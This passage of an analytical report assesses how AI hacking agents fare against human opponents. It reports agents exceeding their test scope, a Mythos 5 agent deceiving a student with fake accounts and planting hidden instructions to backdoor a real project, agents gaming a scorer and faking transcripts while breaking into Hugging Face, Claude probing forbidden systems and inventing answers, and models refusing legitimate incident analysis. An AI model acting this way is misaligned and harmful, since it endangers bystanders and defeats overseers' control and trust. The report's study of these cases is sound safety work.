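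An agent that had escaped control would have no such supervisor, unless another AI system did the job. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes the winning entry at BSidesSF, a Jeopardy contest in San Francisco. In that entry, one model coordinated several others and, when one of them got stuck, passed it useful discoveries from the rest. The coordinating model therefore did at least part of what 0ca did.

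Human help is not always useful, either. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the 17 new challenges of a live 24-hour university contest while 95 people competed, as reported in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, for about $96. The human players could also use an AI assistant, but their vague or incomplete instructions often made it less effective. The comparison slightly favors the AI, because the researchers tried 12 combinations of model and agent software, and 17 of the 41 players they surveyed had never entered a capture-the-flag competition.

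The entrants at NeuroGrid also chose to take part. Somebody who sets up an agent for an AI contest is probably more committed than the average person who signs up for an online hacking event, and that could explain some of the gap. Developers may stay away whether their agents are weak or strong. Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents to "AI vs Humans", and none accepted. A start-up they had not invited asked to join and finished as the top AI team.

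### Have agents solved Jeopardy contests?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call Jeopardy contests "a solved game", based partly on CAI's victory over the other AI teams at NeuroGrid. They report that CAI captured 41 of 45 flags, while Hack The Box reports that the best AI team solved 32 of 36 challenges. Both counts can be right, because 0ca records 45 flags across the 36 challenges, with five flags in one of them. The four flags CAI missed would match the four challenges the best AI team missed if each flag belonged to a different challenge. By either count, the best AI team completed about 90% of the contest.

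CAI's result is impressive, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues overstate the comparison with people. They write that human teams needed more than 24 hours to reach a score that CAI reached in 64 minutes, though elsewhere in the paper they identify the competitor that took 24 hours as 0ca's AI agent.

CAI's developers have better evidence from a 2025 contest on industrial systems held by the security company Dragos. CAI reached 10,000 points about ten minutes before the fastest human team and briefly led more than 1,200 teams, but it finished sixth. Its developers paused it halfway through the 48 hours, which may have lowered its final rank, but by then it had already gone almost four hours without scoring. They acknowledge that a "last 5%" of challenges are hard to automate. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the format is solved, because those challenges often decide who wins.

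Their claim has held up well for contests of easy to medium difficulty. At BSidesSF, only one team came close to solving every challenge in 2025, but 16 teams solved every challenge in 2026. Include Security reports that the top ten teams in 2026 had fully automated the process. Its own player, who came fifth working alone in 2025, estimated that he would have come about 75th in 2026 without AI. Some organisers now restrict AI for this reason. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans language models as "too good at solving CTF challenges", and UMassCTF's *“Old Fashioned” Division* (2026) responds to similar complaints about autonomous agents.

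Agents did worse in harder contests. Include Security wrote in April 2026 that agents working alone could not solve most challenges at DEF CON or at hxp, another leading contest. Models have improved a great deal since then and might now be able to solve these challenges. But the published results show agents performing well only in ordinary contests, and the best human teams still led wherever the challenges were hard enough to separate them from the agents.

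### Mixed teams in 2026

Human-only teams to compare with AI are getting harder to find, because many of the strongest teams now use agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark 2026 had an agent, as did 33 of the top 100. Hack The Box does not claim that the agents caused the high placings. Accounts registered for agents earned only 4.6% of the points across the whole event, though people may also have used AI through their own accounts.

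Fifteen teams completed every challenge, up from three in 2025, and the median solve came 13.8 hours into the event, compared with 26 hours two years earlier. The challenges, the teams and their preparation all changed over that time, so these figures can't show how much AI contributed.

The mixed teams show that people opposing an escaped agent could have agents of their own. For loss of control, the relevant comparison may therefore be between an agent working alone and skilled people who also use AI. A contest in Seoul in July 2026 came close to this comparison. KAIST, a South Korean research university, and the organisers of Codegate, an international hacking competition, entered an autonomous "AI Hacker" in the final as a special guest. 유 (2026) reports in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, an article for the South Korean outlet Newsway, that it came 18th in the general division.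 유 attributes victory in the contest largely to how teams combined several AI models.

Finishing 18th is therefore weak evidence that the agent was worse than unaided people. The result may instead show that good players with several models do better than one autonomous system, although the agent's design and computing budget could also explain it. The Korea Times (2026), in an article produced with the help of generative AI, writes that the agent searched for flaws and repairs while competing with human experts. This does not establish that the other teams could attack the agent or undo its work.

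### Attack-and-defence finals with human teams

The 12 teams in the 2026 DEF CON final, who had come through a qualifier of 686 teams, faced real opposition from one another. The organisers had penalised AI-only solving in the qualifier but allowed unrestricted use of AI in the final, according to 이's article on South Korean teams finishing second and third, *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록*. Apparently no result has been published for an autonomous entrant in that final or in any other recent attack-and-defence contest against human teams. HalCTF, a contest at the same conference, required autonomous agents, but Callahan describes their targets as sandboxed systems and does not mention human defenders.

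A fully autonomous team in a DEF CON final would be a much better test than another Jeopardy contest, because people could respond to what it did. The organisers could also compare its results with those of mixed teams facing the same opponents. Collegiate defence competitions, in which students protect a network from a live human red team, more closely reflect the unequal positions of an intruder and a network's owners.

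## AI agents against live human attackers and defenders in exercises

In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), teams of American students each run a company's network while experienced hackers try to break into it. Anthropic entered Claude as a defending team in 2025 and 2026. Unlike in the puzzle contests, human attackers could watch what Claude did and change their attacks in response. Claude finished around the middle of the field. At the 2026 national final, its hardest contest, it placed ahead of four of the ten student teams.

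Claude was the defender, so these results, like CyberArena's, are relevant to loss of control mainly because they show how well an agent can keep intruders out of machines it already controls.

### Claude's first contests, in 2025

NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025) describes the attackers, or red team, as penetration testing professionals, who break into systems with the owners' permission. Each defending "blue team" has up to eight students, according to UTSA CIAS, the San Antonio centre that organises the competition. Blue teams score points for detecting and responding to intruders, keeping services such as email running, and completing business tasks called injects. As in CyberArena, a team can't win by blocking all traffic. CCDC tests detection better than CyberArena does because its red team tries to stay hidden, although every team knows that an attack is coming.

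| Contest | Length | Claude's placing | Teams placed below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | 8 hours | 10th of 28 | 18 |
| Western regional, March 2025 | 16 hours over two days | 6th of 9 | 3 |
| Western regional, March 2026 | Two days | 5th of 9 | 4 |
| National final, April 2026 | Two days | 7th of 11 | 4 |

In 2025, Claude used a text terminal to manage several machines running different operating systems. Anthropic's staff built Claude's tools and gave separate copies of it specialised jobs, such as securing machines or responding to incidents. They also told it to summarise its progress whenever its working memory was nearly full. At the regional competition, the human teams had to defend physical equipment such as security cameras, but Claude did not, because Anthropic could not reproduce that part of the set-up.

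Claude's tenth place in the qualifier is weak evidence of its ability, because the red team attacked it less aggressively than it attacked the students. An outdated tool, supplied by mistake, also held Claude back. The regional was a fairer test. Anthropic reports that the attacks there damaged human teams' services more than Claude's, but Claude finished sixth of nine.

Several of Claude's failures came from the length of the contests. One server at the regional played an aquarium animation whenever somebody logged in. The animation's text filled Claude's working memory, which triggered an automatic summary. The next copy of Claude started from that summary with no record that it had been trying to log in, and Claude never got into the server. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) quotes Keane Lucas, an Anthropic researcher, as saying a person could stop the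 animation with a single keyboard command.

During the qualifier, repeated summarising led Claude to drift into philosophical musing and stop working. Anthropic says it does not fully understand why. Developers have long since replaced the models tested, but the results show a kind of weakness that short tests miss. An opponent who knew about the aquarium problem could have caused it deliberately on every machine.

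### The 2026 regional and national final

By March 2026 the AI team at the western regional consisted of 30 to 40 Claude agents, run by two Anthropic research fellows. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026) describes the event from an attacker's perspective and is the only source for much of what follows. Qweary believes it was the first sanctioned live contest with an all-AI blue team, but overlooks Claude's entries a year earlier.

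Claude kept fewer services running than most of the student teams and lost more points to the red team. Qweary thinks it answered more injects than all the other teams combined, but the judges found over half of its answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete. As in 2025, the organisers exempted it from equipment that needed a physical connection.

On the second day, Claude printed a letter to the red team boasting that it never slept and had found their control server. The red team replied that it had the wrong address and suggested it look harder at its own services. Soon afterwards, one of them took down the AI team's router. When the connection came back, Claude began restoring services but then started shutting them down, apparently because it mistook its own files for the red team's. It eventually corrected itself, after losing a lot of time.

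Qweary plausibly attributes the shutdowns to the message, but Qweary had proposed sending it, and the loss of the router may have been enough to confuse the agents. If the message did cause the shutdowns, people found a weakness by experimenting on a live opponent. This would be a human counterpart to the ring attack on KataGo, though it took minutes instead of thousands of GPU-days. It would also suggest that people trying to recover machines from an agent might make some progress by misleading it.

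Claude also began probing the red team's own systems, which the rules forbid blue teams to do, and the organisers had to intervene. Qweary does not say whether anyone had told the agents about that rule. Contest organisers can stop an agent that goes beyond its permitted targets, but on the open internet the owners of the systems it probes might be the first to notice.

At the national final a month later, Anthropic's team ran up to 32 agents with little help from staff. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, concludes that AI systems cannot yet match the country's most promising computer science students. That is fair for the best teams, such as Dakota State University's, which won. But *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026), from the university, notes that the student teams had all won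 regional competitions, and Claude finished seventh, above four of them. That is arguably a better result than sixth of nine in a regional.

The placings still don't measure how much Claude improved between the two years. Neither 2026 account identifies the exact model, and the opposition had also changed. The organisers of the western regional had nearly doubled the number of services to defend compared with that season's earlier events, and by then the attackers had their own AI agents.

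### Human attackers who direct AI agents

Two security professionals, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, attacked the AI team at the final, relying heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They sometimes left it attacking while they went out for food. The Star reports that during one lunch break, an agent detected newly installed software on a defended machine, broke in and shared the access with the other agents. But for most of the contest, Cowen and Anderson kept the agents to narrow tasks and watched for mistakes. Another attacker's agent made a serious one when it installed malware on its operator's own computer to see what the malware did.

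Claude was therefore defending against people and AI agents together, so its seventh place can't show how it would do against people alone. The student teams faced human attackers who had AI help. Their situation is closer to that of human defenders who are free to adapt against an AI attacker, except that a person chose the targets and corrected the agents.

The evidence that agents made these attackers more effective is mostly anecdotal. At the western regional, Qweary used Swarnam, a tool that coordinates several Claude agents, and submitted over 30 successful findings on the first day, compared with five to ten per event before. Four of the eight student volunteers on the red team used Swarnam and four did not. Qweary built the tool and calls the difference "immense", but gives no figures for either group. The north-eastern region's red team named Claude its most valuable player after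 spending more than $3,000 on it, according to NECCDC's *Regionals Debrief* (2026).

Human defenders could still do well against attackers with this kind of help. In *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (2026), Qweary describes a student team that repeatedly locked experienced attackers out. The team was the first to find malicious software that the red team had planted on every team's network, and it removed the software before the red team activated it. Its services were almost the only ones to stay up after the activation. The team lost other services and finished sixth, one place above Claude.

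Military exercises also use AI to assist people. Defence Cyber Marvel, the UK Ministry of Defence's main cyber exercise, brought together over 2,500 people from 29 countries in February 2026, with up to 40 blue teams defending against human red teams. In *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*, Garside describes the AI services that Elastic, a security software company, built for the exercise using an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Blue teams could ask an assistant to explain alerts or connect them as parts of a single attack, and red teams had an assistant that answered questions about known weaknesses and attack plans.

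Participants held 2,797 conversations with these assistants, but Garside reports no measured effect on either side's results, and neither side ran autonomously. According to Garside, the organisers set Elastic's endpoint protection to raise alerts without blocking anything, and turned part of it off, because it would otherwise have stopped most of the red teams' software. They allowed full protection only near the end, after the attackers had a firm foothold. An agent could therefore succeed in an exercise like this because the organisers had weakened the defences to give people more practice.

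### ARTEMIS on a live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared ARTEMIS, an AI agent system, with ten professional testers on a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI built ARTEMIS, which worked without human direction. People were using the network during the test. All participants started with a student's account and had about ten hours to work. Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty, plus one to eight points for severity.

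In ARTEMIS, a supervising model runs up to eight other agents in parallel to pursue leads. Lin and colleagues tested two versions.

| Entrant | Valid findings | Total score | Rank among all 15 scored entrants | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 | 1st | – |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 | 2nd | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | 7th | $18 |

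The second-placed version finished 5.2 points ahead of the next professional, less than the eight points given for one critical flaw. The version that cost $18 an hour came seventh. The study's summary mentions that cost close to the second-place result, but the second-placed version, which beat nine of the ten professionals, cost about as much as a professional tester.

ARTEMIS was good at following many leads at once. It also got into an old server that the humans abandoned when their browsers would not load its page. It struggled with graphical interfaces and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found.

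The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge made the conditions less realistic. On the scale of opposition, ARTEMIS therefore faced fixed defences, even though trained people were watching its traffic. The scoring also gave no credit for going unnoticed, so the results show that an agent could find flaws in a real network about as well as most of the professionals, but not whether it could have done so before defenders blocked it.

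### Human defenders against a learning attacker

In one experiment, human defenders were free to respond to an autonomous attacker, though on a very small scale. In *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), 80 people defended a simulated network of six nodes for 40 rounds. The participants worked in software or IT and joined through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In each round, the participant chose one node to protect while the attacker chose one to attack, and the attacker succeeded if the choices differed. The attacker was a small reinforcement-learning program, not a language model, and it learned by trial and error which choices worked best.

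Aref and colleagues based the experiment on cognitive hierarchy theory, which ranks players by how many steps of reasoning they apply to each other. A level-0 player doesn't model the opponent. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 player chooses the best reply to a mixture of level-0 and level-1 opponents.

Suppose a company has two servers, worth 9 and 5, and can guard only one. A level-0 attacker picks at random, so a level-1 defender guards the more valuable server. A level-2 attacker might believe that 40% of defenders choose at random and 60% reason at level 1. It would then expect the more valuable server to be guarded 80% of the time. Attacking that server would gain 1.8 on average (0.2 × 9), and attacking the other would gain 4 (0.8 × 5), so it attacks the less valuable one.

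Half of the participants saw only the payoffs and the results of earlier rounds. The other half also saw forecasts, derived from a model of the attacker, of how the attack might move through the network. On average, participants without forecasts protected 85.3% of the network's value and those with forecasts protected 85.9%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.33).

These percentages look high because an attacker can take only one node per round. If both sides chose at random, the defender would protect 31/36 of the value on average, or 86.1%. The participants may still have done better than chance, because the attacker chose at random less often as the game went on and presumably went after valuable nodes. But good play can raise the score only a little.

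In the last ten rounds, when the attacker was most purposeful, both human groups did slightly better on average than two automated defenders. The automated defenders had been ahead in rounds 11 to 20. Aref and colleagues treat these comparisons as descriptive only, because they compare individual people with repeated runs of a program. The gaps in the last ten rounds were also small, and the results overlapped.

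The experiment showed more clearly that people were predictable. After a successful defence, they chose the same node again 27% to 36% of the time, and after a failure only 8% to 13% of the time. Choosing at random would give 17% in both cases. An attacker that noticed this could target the node a defender had just guarded unsuccessfully, and would find it unguarded 87% to 92% of the time instead of the 83% expected by chance. The attacker in the study didn't model the defender, so it couldn't exploit this pattern. An AI agent that reasoned about human habits would be a harder opponent, and the experiment doesn't show how people would do against one.

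### Why these tests are rare

Of these exercises, only the six-node game put an AI attacker with no human operator against people who were free to adapt. Claude defended in CCDC, people directed the attacking agents, and the university's staff let ARTEMIS through.

Safety is one reason for the shortage. Scanning a live network can interrupt services, and an attack can destroy or expose data. Lin and colleagues had somebody watch the agents at all times, with three separate ways to stop them. For the same reason, they told the IT staff about the test, so it couldn't show whether the staff would catch an unexpected intruder. An isolated network avoids most of the danger, but somebody has to build it and fill it with believable activity.

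Human participants are also expensive, and useful results need many of them. Lin and colleagues paid each professional $2,000 and still had too few for reliable statistical tests. Aref and colleagues estimate that detecting a small difference between two groups of defenders (0.3 standard deviations) would take about 175 people in each group. At $2,000 each, the participants alone would cost $700,000. CCDC avoids much of this expense because the attackers are volunteers and the students want the practice, so adding an agent that attacks without an operator might be fairly cheap. However, each contest would provide only one result per team, and the defenders would be students, not professionals.

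Some of the evidence is not public. Anthropic entered contests quietly through 2025 before publishing its results that August. According to Qweary, it also logged the AI accounts it sponsored for both attackers and defenders at the 2026 western regional. Those logs could show how quickly human teams noticed AI-assisted attacks and which responses worked, but Anthropic does not appear to have published an analysis of them. For now, real incidents offer more public detail than exercises do about what happens when people confront an agent working without a human operator.

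## An agent confronted by a software maintainer in July 2026

In July 2026, an AI agent that AISI was testing tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source program, and a student and the program's maintainer kept the code out. Nobody had planned for the agent to meet human opposition. AISI had told it to attack a simulated network, but it searched the open internet for a way in and picked a target unrelated to the test. The case is rare because the agent had no human operator and the people resisting it had no rules to follow. As far as the student knew, they were dealing with a human hacker.

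### 122 runs and 19 unsanctioned actions

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models over 122 runs. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker could. It also switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous uses of a model. In ten runs, agents went beyond the scope of the test and acted against real people and organisations.

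| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only approved organisations can use, acted outside the test in 21% of its runs, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used what others had left online. If they had been independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) also points out that AISI has not shown that the two models faced matching conditions.

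Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, not separate attacks, so the incident is more useful as a detailed case than as a measure of how often agents behave this way.

### Move and counter-move

According to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, that agent's run lasted 34.5 hours. The agent searched the internet for words related to the range's fictional setting, and coincidental matches led it to two real developers who had no connection with AISI or the test. It reasoned that if it altered a program that one of them maintained, an automatic update would carry the altered version into the simulated network.

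The program was a network scanner hosted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone can propose a change to a project like this, but it takes effect only if a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, accepts it. The agent proposed a change that fixed a real bug but also hid malicious code.

AISI's post credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but a bystander posted the public warning that the change contained malware. Reuters (2026) identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas. More than 20 companies had turned him down for internships, and he was looking to improve his record by contributing to projects.

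The agent replied that the change was harmless. It then used a second account to pose as an engineer who used the program, and said that an independent review had found nothing wrong. Willison (2026) describes a figure from AISI's technical report in which the agent plans to post this endorsement a few minutes after its own denial, so that the two would not look coordinated. The agent also replaced the malicious code with a new version, claimed that the original had been left in by accident, and edited its earlier posts. It also sent the developers messages under invented names, but AISI could not establish whether the developers opened them.

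Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion and stood by his warning. The maintainer then rejected the change "for security reasons". The agent had considered returning under a new identity.

AISI discovered all this separately. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. Within about an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

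That hour was AISI's response time after the alert. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, so agents had been acting against outsiders for at least two days before anyone at AISI noticed. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself. The Hacker News reports that a plan to restrict which websites agents could reach had been waiting since April while AISI prioritised building harder ranges.

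### How well the agent adapted

This agent understood that somebody was opposing it, whereas the agents in *CyberPersistBench* often mistook blocked actions for ordinary errors. It answered the specific accusation, produced supporting testimony and went through three versions of the malicious code, replacing each one after somebody exposed it. Its replies also made a person who was right doubt himself. The range scores discussed earlier don't measure this ability.

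However, the agent changed only how it presented the plan, and the plan itself was hopeless. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it would have put people who installed the program at risk without bringing the agent any closer to solving the range. The agent apparently never discovered this in the 34.5 hours it had.

The circumstances of the dispute also favored the humans. Demir could check the agent's claims by examining and running the code, and friendly accounts could not change what the code did. By rejecting the change, the maintainer lost almost nothing except a bug fix that somebody else could write. Defenders who have to keep a network's services running rarely have a response that sacrifices so little.

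Each further attempt gave the agent another chance to succeed but also left more evidence. The agent had posted hidden instructions for AI coding tools on another project by the same developer, and Demir found those too. The Hacker News reports that he tested them before he warned the maintainer about the proposed change, so the instructions may have exposed the change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports instead that he found the instructions while investigating the change.

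Investigating the agent was risky for Demir as well. When he ran the code, the agent briefly gained control of his isolated environment and searched it for log-in details, but retrieved none. If he had run the code in his ordinary working environment, the agent might have been able to take over his accounts.

### Competence, luck or the agent's errors

AISI concludes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. Success here means getting the code accepted, since doing so could not have solved the agent's task.

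The agent failed in large part because people responded competently. Demir recognised malicious code, tested it safely and held his position against what looked like two experienced developers, and the maintainer listened to him. GitHub's ordinary precautions also helped a little. The site doesn't run automated checks on a newcomer's proposal until a maintainer approves them, and The Hacker News reports that this approval was never given. But this precaution would not have protected the project if the agent had convinced the maintainer.

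A competent person was there only by luck. Demir had no responsibility for the program and came across it while trying to improve his job prospects. The maintainer might have spotted the malware without him, but there is no way to tell. AISI was also lucky that the agent used Tor, which its general monitoring could detect. An agent doing the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

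I think the agent's errors mattered least in the confrontation. They meant its larger plan would fail, but the maintainer's reason for rejecting the code was not that it would fail to reach a simulated network. An agent with a sound plan and the same code would have faced the same two people, and would probably have lost to them too.

The agent might have succeeded with another project. If maintainers rejected 90% of proposals like this one, each deciding independently, an agent that approached 20 projects would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a security researcher interviewed by Reuters, expects autonomous agents to increase the scale of such attempts dramatically, and Gooding worries about projects that are already short of reviewers.

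The assumption of independence is probably too pessimistic, because people warn one another. Demir's warning was public, GitHub suspended the false accounts, and AISI and GitHub later removed what the agents had left behind. But the agents cooperated too. In a separate Mythos 5 run, the agent publicly posted the access key for its GitHub account. Agents in three other runs, including the GPT-5.6 Sol run, found the key and used it, and the first agent left them written instructions for sharing the account. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent posted the key to help the others. The Hacker News and Gooding report that its own malicious code needed the key, which would mean that the cooperation came later. GitHub eventually suspended the account, and the agent appealed while posing as a human.

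Neither Demir nor the maintainer could stop the agent. They could only refuse its requests, and it could then try something else. AISI could stop it because it was running on AISI's machines, and none of the agents tried to break out of them, unlike those that attacked Hugging Face earlier in the month. This was therefore not a loss of control as defined here. People facing an escaped agent could also refuse its requests, but they would have nobody to call who could end the run within an hour.

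### Why the agent left the test

A mistake in the instructions probably contributed. SC Media reports that AISI gave agents on the harder range a prompt written for the easier one. According to Gooding, the error put the intended way into the network off limits in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs. An agent that believes it has no permitted solution has more reason to break the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents in some other runs acted outside the test despite having the correct instructions.

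AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had open internet access and no filters. That seems a fair point about the access, but the deception is harder to dismiss because AISI had relied on the models' training to prevent it without an explicit ban. The flaws in the set-up make the incident a poor guide to how often agents will start such conflicts, but they do little to weaken the evidence of how this conflict went once it had begun.

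AISI could not determine whether the agent thought it was dealing with real people. Shortly before proposing the change, the agent concluded in its reasoning that GitHub was probably real, but iTnews reports that it still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. AISI worked from summaries of the agent's reasoning, which may not accurately reflect why the agent acted as it did.

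Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later studied this question directly in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreating the situation in simulations for AISI. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. The model frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Editing the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not lower the attack rate.

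Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated, but never for thinking that they were real, so its errors on this question always favoured continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent problems in other companies' models.

These results make it less likely that the agent attacked because it mistakenly believed the people were not real. If that were the reason, better information should have prevented the attack. The evidence is not conclusive, because the replays were simulations and the model may not have believed the summary. Still, Demir would probably have gained little by persuading the agent that he was a real person.

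Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day, 23 October. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays from one point in the original run, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% applies only to an agent that has already reached that point. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same figure as AISI for how many of AISI's actual runs included unsanctioned actions of any kind, nine of 43.

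AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the replays as tests, in which case they might behave worse in a real conflict. Even in simulations, newer models do not always behave better. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type more often than earlier OpenAI models.

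The October studies were separate, although Kumari calls them a joint review. They came from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which built the model, so each organisation had a stake in the findings. In August AISI announced that it also intended METR to carry out an independent review, whose scope AISI and METR were still working out.

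## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and how defenders found it

Two weeks before the dispute on GitHub, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, and within about a day they had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's servers. They got much further than the agent on GitHub, but for most of that time nobody was resisting them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, but nobody knew whose they were for another week.

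### What the agents were trying to achieve

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a flag as proof. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the test from the internet.

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For this report, two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

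ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. Most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had an impossible task. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found an unsanctioned message board and began working together. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents in the test, but they included over 90% of the 533 agents that were established on the board when the attack began. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

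Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to the summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject such a flag, and they hoped records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would help them fool it.

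METR's explanation is probably better, because METR could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer their motive from their actions. METR also found that the scorer did not check transcripts. The agents could apparently have gotten perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents were therefore most concerned about an opponent that did not exist, an automated checker. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contain false entries. As far as METR could tell, these were all small trials. Wherever METR found an agent's reasoning about this, the agent was trying to deceive the scorer rather than people.

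### Coordination without an opponent

One agent handed out roughly 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Agents specialised, developed conventions for claiming and vetoing tasks, and passed their notes to others with more budget left. Some volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their chance of passing, because the results would help the group. METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent could not have, although cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict and no agent found the general method of cheating they all wanted.

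METR warns that its account may be too flattering. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Copies of Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board for the period, and it could not run the research model itself because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. The counts of participating agents are therefore more reliable than the account of how well they were organised.

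Coordination matters for loss of control because a group of agents might survive the loss of some members. The intrusion is a poor test of this. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply, but the loss of so many agents would have reduced it whether or not they included the coordinators. METR thinks some outside process probably ended the runs, but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face did not lock the agents out until the following day.

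### What opposed the agents at each stage

| Date in July (UTC) | What the agents did | What stood in their way | Did people respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | Reached the internet and sought access to data on Hugging Face | OpenAI's network controls, Hugging Face's screening of bots, approval by dataset owners | Only to requests for access |
| 11, about 04:40 to 16:00 | Read data from a Hugging Face server, then ran their own commands on one | Fixed defences | No |
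| 11 to 12, overnight | Gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers | Limits on permissions, alerts that nobody connected | No |
| 12, after 01:30 | Continued with far fewer agents | The unexplained end of many runs | Apparently not |
| 13 | Lost their access | Hugging Face's security team | Yes |

The agents spent nearly all of this time on technical obstacles. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered had failed. These failures did little more than slow the agents down, as in a static test, because nobody acted on the traces they left.

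According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of the company's security systems produced warnings during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or put them together. The timing cannot have helped, since the agents were most active on Saturday, which accounted for 44% of the recovered actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday the 13th. If so, the agents had more than two days between first reading the company's data and facing anyone trying to stop them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

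Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, helped by a language model that sorts security alerts and had connected several of them. It then revoked the stolen credentials, closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and contacted the cloud provider Modal to get the agents off a customer's system they had been working from. It also used AI to reconstruct the agents' actions in hours instead of the usual days. Forlini reports that Anthropic's models refused much of this work on safety grounds, so the staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

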